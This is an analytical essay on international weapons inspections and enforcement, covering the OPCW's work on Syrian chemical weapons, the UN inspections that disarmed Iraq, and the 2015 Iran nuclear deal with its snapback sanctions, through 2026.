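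The finding was also evidence about the missing stockpile. If Syria's air force dropped sarin three years after the country had supposedly given up its chemical weapons, its declaration could not have covered the whole programme. The Executive Council drew that conclusion in July 2020 and gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks and anything else it still had, and to resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these things.

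In April 2021 the Conference took away Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. No member had ever received such a penalty, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The penalty came four years after the attacks and did very little harm to Assad's government. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained a member with the same obligations. It could have recovered its rights by meeting the 2020 demands, but Assad stayed in power for more than three and a half years without doing so. L, the loss from being caught, was apparently too small to change his mind.

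### Inspectors with a willing host

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites the following March. The new government let them interview former weapons experts and copy thousands of pages of records. Samples from rotting, buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

The inspectors' work in Syria was complicated even with a willing host. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the inspectors had to leave the country for several weeks because of threats in the region.

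When inspectors returned to high-priority sites in May, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the bombs matched those used in the Al-Lataminah attacks, and some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. In June Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions. The inspectors had been right for years that the old declaration was incomplete, but they could not find these weapons until the government changed.

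The 2021 decision required Syria to meet all the 2020 demands before its rights were restored. In November 2025 the Conference relaxed this condition, letting the Executive Council take progress into account instead. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. Relaxing the condition was sensible, since the people who had broken the rules were no longer in charge and the new government was helping to find the weapons. But it also meant that members could relax a fixed condition when they no longer wanted to keep it.

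In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Syria's foreign minister said these were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014 (Xinhua, *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي*, 2026). On 26 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, Shatta reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

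### What the findings were good for

Russia could block punishment at the United Nations but not remove the findings from the public record. The findings named the Syrian air force, which gave the OPCW's members grounds to suspend Syria despite the deadlock in the Security Council. The Investigation and Identification Team kept working after Assad fell and issued its fifth report in early 2026.

Governments could also act on the findings on their own, without a Security Council vote. In January 2017 the United States imposed sanctions on 18 Syrian officials, citing the Joint Investigative Mechanism's work, but this did not stop the attacks on Al-Lataminah two months later. Such sanctions can freeze an official's assets abroad, but this may matter little to an official who keeps his money at home and expects his government to survive.

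The findings may matter more in court. The OPCW gives its information to a UN body that collects evidence of serious crimes in Syria for use in prosecutions. The General Assembly created that body in 2016, so no Security Council member could veto it. While Assad ruled, his officials had little to fear from Syrian courts, but that has started to change. By May 2026 the new authorities had arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in chemical weapons, according to Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026).

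It is unclear how much the OPCW's evidence contributed to those arrests, or whether that evidence will lead to convictions. But the OPCW is treating the remaining weapons as evidence as well as a danger, so its plans for destroying them quickly on site have to preserve anything that could help show who used chemical weapons.

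## What did inspectors backed by the threat of force achieve in Iraq?

Assad's government could ignore the OPCW for years because it faced few consequences for doing so. Iraq was in a much weaker position after losing the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors could search any site, take documents away and have weapons destroyed. An oil embargo would last until the Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, and several governments were willing to bomb Iraq if it refused to comply. By the late 1990s Iraq had almost no banned weapons left. The United States and Britain still invaded in 2003, looking for weapons that no longer existed.

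### The buildings nobody had declared

Iraq joined the NPT in the 1970s and accepted IAEA safeguards. Inspectors checked the nuclear material and installations Iraq had declared, but for a decade they failed to detect its secret weapons programme. Most of the hidden work went on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre, according to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004). Baute, who headed the agency's Iraq office, thinks that broader rights of access would have prevented this and that more precise accounting of the declared material would have made little difference.

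Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led the UN inspectors in Iraq after the war, recalls in *Iraq Disarmed* (2023) that the agency had even praised Iraq's "exemplary" record. Baute blames the failure on a general assumption that NPT members would keep their word. He adds that the agency could have learned more by combining published information with what other governments knew.

Baker recounts how Iraq's near miss led governments to strengthen the system. The resulting Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors more information and wider access.

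### Anywhere, at any time

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres, and everything connected with nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it held. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would handle the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA the nuclear one. UNSCOM could also name sites that Iraq had not declared.

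The Council allowed 45 days for the inspections and destruction once it had approved a plan, but the work was still unfinished more than seven years later.

Ekéus knew of only one precedent, the commission that the victors of the First World War created to disarm Germany. He says the United States wanted UNSCOM to handle the nuclear work too, because the IAEA had missed so much, but France and Britain objected. As a compromise, the Council gave the job to the agency's Director General personally. This bypassed the agency's Board of Governors, which disliked intrusive inspections, and avoided the slow route that a finding about North Korea later took to the Council.

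In May 1991 Iraq agreed in writing to accept inspections without notice and to let inspectors copy records, interview people, take samples and photograph sites from the air. It then hid equipment from them. In August the UN Security Council's *Resolution 707 (1991)* demanded unrestricted access to every site, record and vehicle the inspectors wanted to see. It also ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

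The Council ordered that halt, but the inspectors had some power of their own. In February 1992 the Council's President confirmed that UNSCOM alone would decide which items Iraq had to destroy. Al Atheer was Iraq's centre for designing a nuclear weapon. The IAEA had it destroyed while Iraq still denied its purpose, which Iraq admitted only in 1995. If the inspectors had been able only to report, Iraq could have spent those years disputing what the site was for.

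In October 1991, Resolution 715 approved long-term monitoring to stop Iraq from rebuilding its banned weapons programs. In the UN Security Council debate, Iraq's representative called the plan "a new type of occupation", and his government did not accept it until November 1993.

Paragraph 22 of Resolution 687 provided the economic pressure by keeping the embargo on Iraq's exports in place until the Security Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. Because the sanctions were already in force, any permanent member could veto lifting them, and, as with snapback, inaction hurt the accused government. Russia could later use its veto to protect Syria because the sanctions proposed there were new.

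The arrangement gave Iraq a reason to comply only if it believed the embargo would end. In 1994 and again in 1995, Iraq threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting it.

### What was destroyed

UNSCOM (1998) lists what Iraq had destroyed under its supervision by March 1998:

| Programme | Destroyed under supervision |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 48 operational long-range missiles, 6 mobile launchers, 60 fixed launch pads finished or under construction, 30 chemical warheads |
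| Chemical | 38,537 filled and empty munitions, 690 tonnes of agent, more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients, 426 pieces of production equipment |
| Biological | The whole of Al-Hakam, the main production plant, and other equipment |

The Project on Defense Alternatives, working from UN reports, gives somewhat different totals, including 760 tonnes of chemical agent. It also counts 16 destroyed buildings that Iraq had used for nuclear weapons work. According to the IAEA, inspectors had removed all of Iraq's plutonium and highly enriched uranium from the country by early 1994.

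These figures leave out the weapons Iraq destroyed in secret. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had not declared chemical weapons and 89 ballistic missiles, and said it had destroyed most of them the previous summer. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) counts 85 operational missiles that Iraq hid and 48 that it declared. By that count, Iraq had hidden almost two thirds of its operational missiles, as well as all its biological weapons.

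Iraq destroyed these weapons soon after the first inspectors arrived, which suggests that it was afraid of being caught with them. If so, the inspections removed more weapons than the inspectors saw. But Iraq had broken the rule that it must destroy weapons under supervision, and it did not hand over records that could prove what it had done. Inspectors spent years digging fragments out of the desert. Iraq said it had destroyed more than 1,000 of one type of aerial bomb, but the remains were in such poor condition that inspectors could not account for about 500 of the bombs.

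### Four days in a car park

In September 1991 IAEA inspectors found a large collection of documents about Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials took some of the papers back. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, the officials would not let them leave with it, and the team spent four days in a car park. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq let the inspectors go, with the documents, after the President of the Security Council threatened enforcement.

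The Americans at Votkinsk could keep a railcar in place only as long as the Soviets agreed. The inspectors in Baghdad could not have fought their way out either, but some of the governments backing them had just defeated Iraq in a war.

Threats did not always work in time. In July 1992 Iraq kept a team of inspectors out of its Agriculture Ministry. UNSCOM had reliable information that the building held an archive on banned weapons. The Security Council declared the refusal a material breach of the ceasefire resolution, and the inspectors eventually got in. Their findings were consistent with someone having removed material while they waited.

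In January 1993 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM fly its own aircraft into the country. American, British and French planes bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq then said the flights could resume, according to UNSCOM's chronology. The raids were also a response to Iraqi incursions into the demilitarised zone on the Kuwaiti border. That summer Iraq refused to allow monitoring cameras at two missile test stands, but this time it gave way after a warning.

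These disputes were all about access, and everyone could see that Iraq was refusing it. Nobody could make such a precise threat over a false declaration until someone had shown that it was false.

### The chicken farm

In 1992 Iraq said its biological weapons programme had been purely defensive. UNSCOM collected evidence that this was untrue, and on 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. It still denied having put biological agents into weapons.

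On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk and decided to make its own disclosures first. According to UNSCOM's chronology, Iraq admitted to a much larger biological programme, including weapons, and handed over large amounts of documentation from a chicken farm, where it claimed Kamel had hidden the papers. The documents led to further admissions about VX, a nerve agent, and about nuclear weapons. Baute adds that Iraq gave details of an attempt to extract bomb material from reactor fuel.

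Inspectors supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, in May and June 1996. It had stood for more than five years after the ceasefire, even though inspectors held extraordinary powers throughout that time.

Two ambassadors on the Security Council, Türk and van Walsum (1999), circulated UNSCOM's last disarmament report to Council members in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*. The report concedes that Iraq had "very substantially misled" the inspectors for four years. UNSCOM had to revise earlier favourable conclusions because it had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value, much as the IAEA had done before the war.

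The inspectors still deserve some of the credit for the disclosures of 1995. Their evidence led Iraq to first admit to a biological weapons programme five weeks before Kamel defected, and Baute says the IAEA had already uncovered the nuclear programme in broad outline. But much of the rest depended on his defection, which no inspection system can plan for.

Even after these disclosures, Iraq had not given up on long-range missiles. In November 1995 Jordan intercepted a large shipment of missile components bound for Iraq. UNSCOM later recovered similar parts from the Tigris, where Iraqis involved in the purchase had allegedly thrown them.

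### Inspectors and spies

That August, Israeli intelligence had told Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector, that Iraq was trying to buy missile gyroscopes from a Russian company, according to PBS. UNSCOM depended on this kind of help. The *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, says the Security Council never gave UNSCOM a regular UN budget. By October 1996 it had spent close to $120 million, mainly from frozen Iraqi assets and donations. Governments paid the salaries of most of its experts, lent it surveillance aircraft, analysed its samples and told it where to look.

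Some governments also took information out of the inspections. Coe and Vaynman mention that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams. This probably did lasting damage, because it gave Iraq a reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had nothing to hide. An official who kept a team out of a presidential palace might have been protecting a weapons archive or protecting the president from an air strike. Obstruction therefore became weaker evidence of cheating, and other governments found Iraq's complaints easier to believe.

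In November 1997 Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave, and the chairman temporarily withdrew most of the others. Iraq had been hiding weapons since its first declarations in 1991, so spying does not fully explain its resistance.

However, inspectors could hardly have managed without intelligence. Otherwise, they would have had to rely heavily on Iraq's own list of sites, as the IAEA did before the war. The Washington Institute reports that most governments with information about Iraq's purchases were at first reluctant to share it, but came to trust UNSCOM's discretion. In his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Council he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

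An obvious compromise is to let inspectors receive intelligence but share nothing except their own reports. UN rules already forbade inspectors to take instructions from any government, but such a rule is hard to enforce when governments pay the inspectors and operate the aircraft.

### The bombing that ended inspections

UNSCOM began systematically investigating Iraq's concealment methods in late 1996. Iraq resisted, and some permanent members of the Security Council grew uneasy about UNSCOM's tough approach. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, flew to Baghdad in early 1998 and negotiated access to eight presidential sites. Inspectors finished their first visits there in April.

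In July an inspection team found a document on Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s. It showed that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so about 6,000 more might have been unaccounted for. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and kept it, despite the Council's demands. The inspectors had the same rights as the team in the car park seven years earlier, but this time the threats backing them did not make Iraq return the document.

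On 31 October 1998 Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM. Four days later, UNSCOM told the Security Council that it could no longer offer any assurance that Iraq was complying. In December the inspectors withdrew, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox. UNSCOM never went back. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) says the operation "resulted in the death" of the commission, which had already dismantled most of Iraq's banned capabilities.

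The 1993 air raids restored an inspection right within days. In 1998 Iraq had already decided to do without inspectors, and the bombing left other governments with no one on the ground to see what Iraq did next. According to Baute, speculation filled the gap, and some analysts took worst-case guesses at face value.

They also had UNSCOM's list of unresolved questions. Iraq said it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas and claimed the gas would have degraded by then. But inspectors had recovered a dozen similar shells in which the mustard was still 94 to 97% pure after seven years. The inspectors also could not confirm Iraq's claim that it had made only 3.9 tonnes of VX.

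Iraq argued in August 1998 that UNSCOM should either prove Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM answered that the burden of proof was on Iraq, because Iraq controlled the information. This rule was sensible for forcing a secretive government to open its files, but it worked badly if the government had destroyed both the weapons and the records, because it then could not prove its innocence.

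### Back under Resolution 1441

Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, set up an "enhanced inspection regime" and required Iraq to cooperate immediately, unconditionally and actively. UNMOVIC inspected for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, again handled nuclear inspections. Inspections resumed on 27 November, as American and British forces were gathering in the region.

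Inspectors had much better access than in the 1990s, which Blix thought "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) records another 237 inspections at 148 locations, covering more than 1,600 buildings. Iraq let the agency into every place it asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes. But inspectors asked to speak privately with 54 scientists and managed only 14 such interviews.

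The inspectors also got Iraq to destroy weapons. A panel of experts convened by UNMOVIC calculated that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly beyond the 150-kilometre limit, although Iraq insisted that it could not. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, their warheads and about 380 illegally imported engines, UN News reported. Iraq began on 1 March. By 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003), although Blix later gave the Council a figure of 50 missiles.

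Few inspectors have come closer to having the power to halt what they inspect. Blix judged that a weapon was illegal and told Iraq to destroy it, and Iraq, which was expecting an invasion, complied. UNMOVIC also had two casting chambers for missile motors destroyed. Iraq had rebuilt them after UNSCOM destroyed the originals.

Inspectors checked several claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and found no evidence to support them. Intelligence agencies had claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, but inspectors found only mobile food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment. They used ground-penetrating radar at several suspected underground sites and found no weapons facilities. The IAEA concluded that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were forgeries. Others suspected that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes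 for enriching uranium, but the IAEA found no evidence that they were for anything except rockets.

Blix and ElBaradei asked for more time but did not say that Iraq was free of banned weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war, ElBaradei said in January that he could provide credible assurance about the nuclear programme within "the next few months". On 7 March Blix said that resolving the main remaining questions would take months rather than weeks or years. Neither man had reported that Iraq was failing to comply or that inspectors could not finish their work, according to the Inquiry.

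The last inspections took place on 17 March. The inspectors flew out on 18 March with Iraq's full cooperation, and the war began on 19 March.

### What the occupiers found

After the invasion, the United States and Britain could search without a hostile government in the way. Their Iraq Survey Group had more than 1,200 experts and unlimited access, according to the Acronym Institute. Its conclusions were close to what the inspectors had reported:

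| | Inspectors in 2003 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No evidence of a revived programme, but the review was unfinished | Iraq ended the programme after the 1991 war |
| Chemical | No evidence of a revived programme, but old weapons remained unaccounted for | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and only a few old munitions remained |
| Biological | No evidence of a revived programme, but old agents remained unaccounted for | Iraq destroyed its stockpile after the 1991 war, but kept a secret network of laboratories suitable for research |

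Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that Charles Duelfer, who led the later part of the search, presented these findings to the US Senate in October 2004. His predecessor, David Kay, had mentioned the laboratories in an interim report.

The Iraq Survey Group also judged that Saddam had never abandoned his intention to resume work on chemical weapons once sanctions ended, though it found no formal written plan for reviving the banned programmes. His intention is some of the best evidence that coercion worked, because if he still wanted the weapons but did not rebuild them, the most likely reason is the pressure he was under.

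It is harder to say how much of that pressure came from inspections. Sanctions limited what Iraq could buy, and the 1991 war had destroyed some facilities. ElBaradei credited "a combination of sanctions and inspections". During the four years without inspectors, sanctions continued and Iraq apparently made no new chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so sanctions may have been enough to stop it for that long. But they did not stop it from importing missile engines, and without inspectors nobody outside Iraq could be sure that it wasn't making the other weapons.

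### A war the inspectors could not stop

Under Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC in 1999, the Council intended to suspend sanctions on Iraq if both inspection bodies reported 120 days of full cooperation. The inspectors had no such formal role in decisions about force, and no resolution required governments to wait for an adverse finding from Blix or ElBaradei before invading.

The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches of the ceasefire had revived the UN Security Council's 1990 authorisation to use force. Many other governments rejected this argument, and the Council never voted to authorise the invasion. The Council could not have passed a resolution to stop it either, because both countries had a veto.

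A rule requiring a finding by the inspectors would have made the war harder to justify, but might not have prevented it. Iraq destroyed its missiles on Blix's order because it feared an invasion, and he had no comparable way to make Washington wait. The threat of force that had gained the inspectors access also followed a timetable they did not control. Blix recalls in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that American patience seemed to run out at about the time Iraq became more forthcoming.

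More inspections might not have changed minds in Washington quickly. Suppose a government was 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons but, given Iraq's record of hiding things, thought inspectors had only a one-in-five chance of finding them. If the inspectors found nothing, the government should still have been about 88% sure. Even if it had thought their chance was four in five, it should still have been about 64% sure.

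The mistake was to treat gaps in Iraq's accounts as proof of weapons. According to the United Nations, Blix warned the Security Council against this in June 2003, after the invasion, saying it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" just because it was unaccounted for.

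## Did an automatic sanctions trigger keep inspection working in Iran?

Iraq stayed under sanctions until the Security Council agreed to lift them. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted sanctions on Iran early, in exchange for nuclear limits and close inspection. To keep up the pressure, it let any of the other governments in the deal restore UN sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent, a step known as snapback. Inspection worked well for about five years, but nobody completed snapback until September 2025. By then Iran had been over the limits for six years, and Israel and the United States had bombed its enrichment plants. The IAEA no longer knows where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is.

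In 2006, before the automatic trigger existed, the IAEA's Board used an ordinary referral to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when it refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The referral also set inspection back. Iran had applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily since December 2003 but stopped in February 2006, the month of the referral, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board.

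### From the mine to the centrifuge

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% for fifteen years and its stockpile of enriched gas at 300 kilograms. Iran also had to fill the openings in the core of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete, so that it could not make plutonium there.

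Inspectors monitored much more than the enrichment plants. They could track uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20. Instruments on the plants' pipes measured enrichment continuously, and electronic seals recorded any tampering. Iran's nuclear imports were reviewed through a separate channel. Iraq had hidden its weapons programme in undeclared buildings. With this monitoring in place, a secret enrichment plant in Iran would also have needed a secret supply of uranium and centrifuges.

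The deal's terms allowed some of the most intrusive inspection any country has accepted, and Wan and colleagues score it just behind the American treaties with Moscow. The inspection was also cheap. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring the deal and applying the Additional Protocol in Iran at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from extra contributions.

### Twenty-four days to open a door

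The deal had a separate procedure for places Iran had not declared. INSS, an Israeli research institute, points out that only the IAEA could start it. A government with a suspicion therefore had to persuade the agency first. The agency would explain its concern, and Iran could answer it or propose an alternative to a visit.

If Iran and the inspectors had not settled the matter within 14 days of the request for access, it went to the Joint Commission, whose eight members were Iran, the European Union, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The commission had seven days to advise, by at least five votes, on what Iran should do. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The Americans and Europeans had exactly five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access.

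Critics complained that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site, but that depends on what was there. Uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) mentions traces at undeclared sites that Western officials suspect come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. Computers, or explosives tested without uranium, would be much easier to move.

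The biggest access dispute of these years did not test the 24-day limit. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared locations under the Additional Protocol, which sets no deadline for resolving such disputes, and Iran refused access for about seven months. The United States had already left the deal, so the Western members of the Joint Commission were one vote short of the five they needed.

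### Turning the veto around

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and set out how the old sanctions could return. The complaining government first had to go through the deal's own dispute process:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Joint Commission tries to settle the complaint | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both consider it | 15 days |
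| The Joint Commission considers the board's non-binding opinion | 5 days |
| The complaining government notifies the Security Council, which must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted | 30 days |

If no Council member proposed that resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to propose it. If the Council did not adopt it, all six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again after the thirtieth day.

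The only resolution up for a vote was one to keep the sanctions off. Russia could vote for it, but if Britain, France or the United States vetoed it, the sanctions would return. No country could therefore use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from the sanctions.

The inspectors could supply evidence for a complaint, but the resolution did not require them to find a violation. The complaining government needed only to believe that another had seriously failed to meet its commitments.

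The timetable made sense for the programme the deal allowed. The US government estimated that Iran, starting from those limits, would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. An access dispute could take 24 days, the dispute process 35 and snapback 30, for a total of 89 days. That left about nine months for the sanctions to put pressure on Iran.

Iran said in advance that it would treat the return of UN sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal, and the resolution notes this statement. Iran said the same about any return of the American sanctions.

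### Kept, then taken apart

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, and the sanctions were lifted. For the next three years the IAEA found Iran within the uranium limits. Iran twice went slightly over its limit for heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected the excess each time.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the inspectors had reported no serious breach. Iran stayed within the deal's uranium limits for more than a year. It then broke them one at a time, starting with the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019. It enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

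By the time uranium has gone from 3.67% to 60%, most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is done. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, reaching 90% means removing about 992 of the others, and the centrifuges have already removed about 988 of them at 60%.

Iran cut back the inspections too. In February 2021 it again stopped applying the Additional Protocol, stopped giving early notice of new plants, and ended the agency's access to its centrifuge workshops. In June 2022 it removed cameras the agency had installed under the deal. UN News' *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024) reports that Iran had also withdrawn its approval of several inspectors.

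Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and measured what came out, so Iran's largest breach took place in full view. By the IAEA's estimate, this is what Iran had on 13 June 2025:

| Material | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Gas, enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Gas, enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Gas, enriched up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Gas, enriched up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
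| Total | 9,874.9 |

The deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of gas, which would contain about 203 kilograms of uranium. Iran had almost 49 times that amount. The material enriched to 60% alone held up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at the agency's planning figure of 25 kilograms each. That matches a public warning from Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% material, and the other eight kilograms are an estimate from the plants' operating records.

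Snapback was also too slow for a stockpile like this. It needed 30 days, and the agency assumes that a state could turn highly enriched uranium compounds into bomb components in one to three weeks.

### One day between the finding and the bombs

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The finding therefore concerned Iran's basic obligations under the NPT rather than the limits in the 2015 deal. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it did not yet report Iran to the Security Council.

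The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's reasons included safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Grossi had come close to condemning them on the first day of the bombing, when he told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he did not name anyone. He responded to the suspension by saying that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any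 circumstances.

### Europe uses the trigger

Britain, France and Germany sent the Security Council their complaint on 28 August 2025. Resolution 2231 and its snapback provision would expire on 18 October, ten years after the deal took effect. Because the process took 30 days, they had to complain by about mid-September or lose the option.

Britain, France and Germany wanted Iran to give inspectors full access and return to the deal's limits, according to Middle East Eye. On 9 September, twelve days after their complaint, IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared sites, including the bombed ones. In a statement published by the IAEA (2025), Grossi called the agreement an important step in the right direction.

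It did not satisfy the Europeans. Russia and China proposed delaying the decision until 18 April 2026, but only four of the Council's fifteen members voted in favor. Nine opposed the proposal and two abstained, so it would have failed even without a veto. The sanctions came back on 28 September.

Iran declared the Cairo agreement void, and formally ended it on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for more reports on Iran's stockpile. By then Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

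But Iran still gave inspectors some access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) shows that inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities in October and November. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant that was in early construction and held no nuclear material. Iran still refused to let them into any of the bombed sites.

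Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. The agency expected technical discussions in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency again stopped its inspections.

In June the inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station, and a few days later the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand access elsewhere, according to a resolution published by the IAEA. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding, whereas it had referred North Korea on the day it found a breach. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the UK government and its allies, calls the referral of Iran a "mandatory action" that the Board had postponed to give Iran more chances.

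Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any Council action on it. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that in October Grossi used a Council meeting to ask Iran for immediate access. A month later, Iran still had not granted it.

### What inspectors can still account for

The agency's reports of 2026 leave it with detailed knowledge of one power station and very little else:

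| Subject | What the agency knows |
|---|---|
| Bushehr power station | Inspectors visited in June and September 2026 |
| Other undamaged facilities | Nothing since the February 2026 attacks |
| Bombed facilities | No access since June 2025 |
| Enriched uranium | An estimate for 13 June 2025, but not its present size, form or location |
| Centrifuges | No reliable inventory, because access to the workshops ended in February 2021 |
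| Isfahan enrichment plant | Neither its exact location nor whether it holds nuclear material |

Diplomats believe the Isfahan enrichment plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets of the June 2025 strikes, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA relied partly on commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic in early 2026 at the entrance to a tunnel at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

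This is worse than an ordinary missed inspection, because inspectors rely on an unbroken record of seals, cameras and measurements, called continuity of knowledge. Once the record has a gap, they have to find and measure the material again. In July 2025 the agency told Iran that the monthly check of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports the Western complaint that the gap had reached a year and a half.

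None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb or has moved its uranium to a secret plant, but the agency cannot rule out either possibility. Much of the material may be under rubble.

### Who broke the bargain?

Iran's account starts in 2018, when the United States brought back its sanctions while Iran was within the uranium limits. Iran had said in 2015 that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. It argues that its later enrichment was a response to an American breach, that the Europeans had no right to punish it for this, and that snapback is "null and void".

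At a Security Council meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, the British representative cited more than 60 IAEA reports over six years documenting Iran's nuclear escalation. Britain argues that the three European governments followed Resolution 2231 exactly, so the six earlier resolutions are in force again and bind every UN member.

According to another United Nations transcript, Russia answers that those resolutions lost their force in 2015, that nobody validly invoked snapback, and that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule. The resolution's expiry clause does not apply if snapback restored the sanctions, so the argument depends on whether the European complaint was valid.

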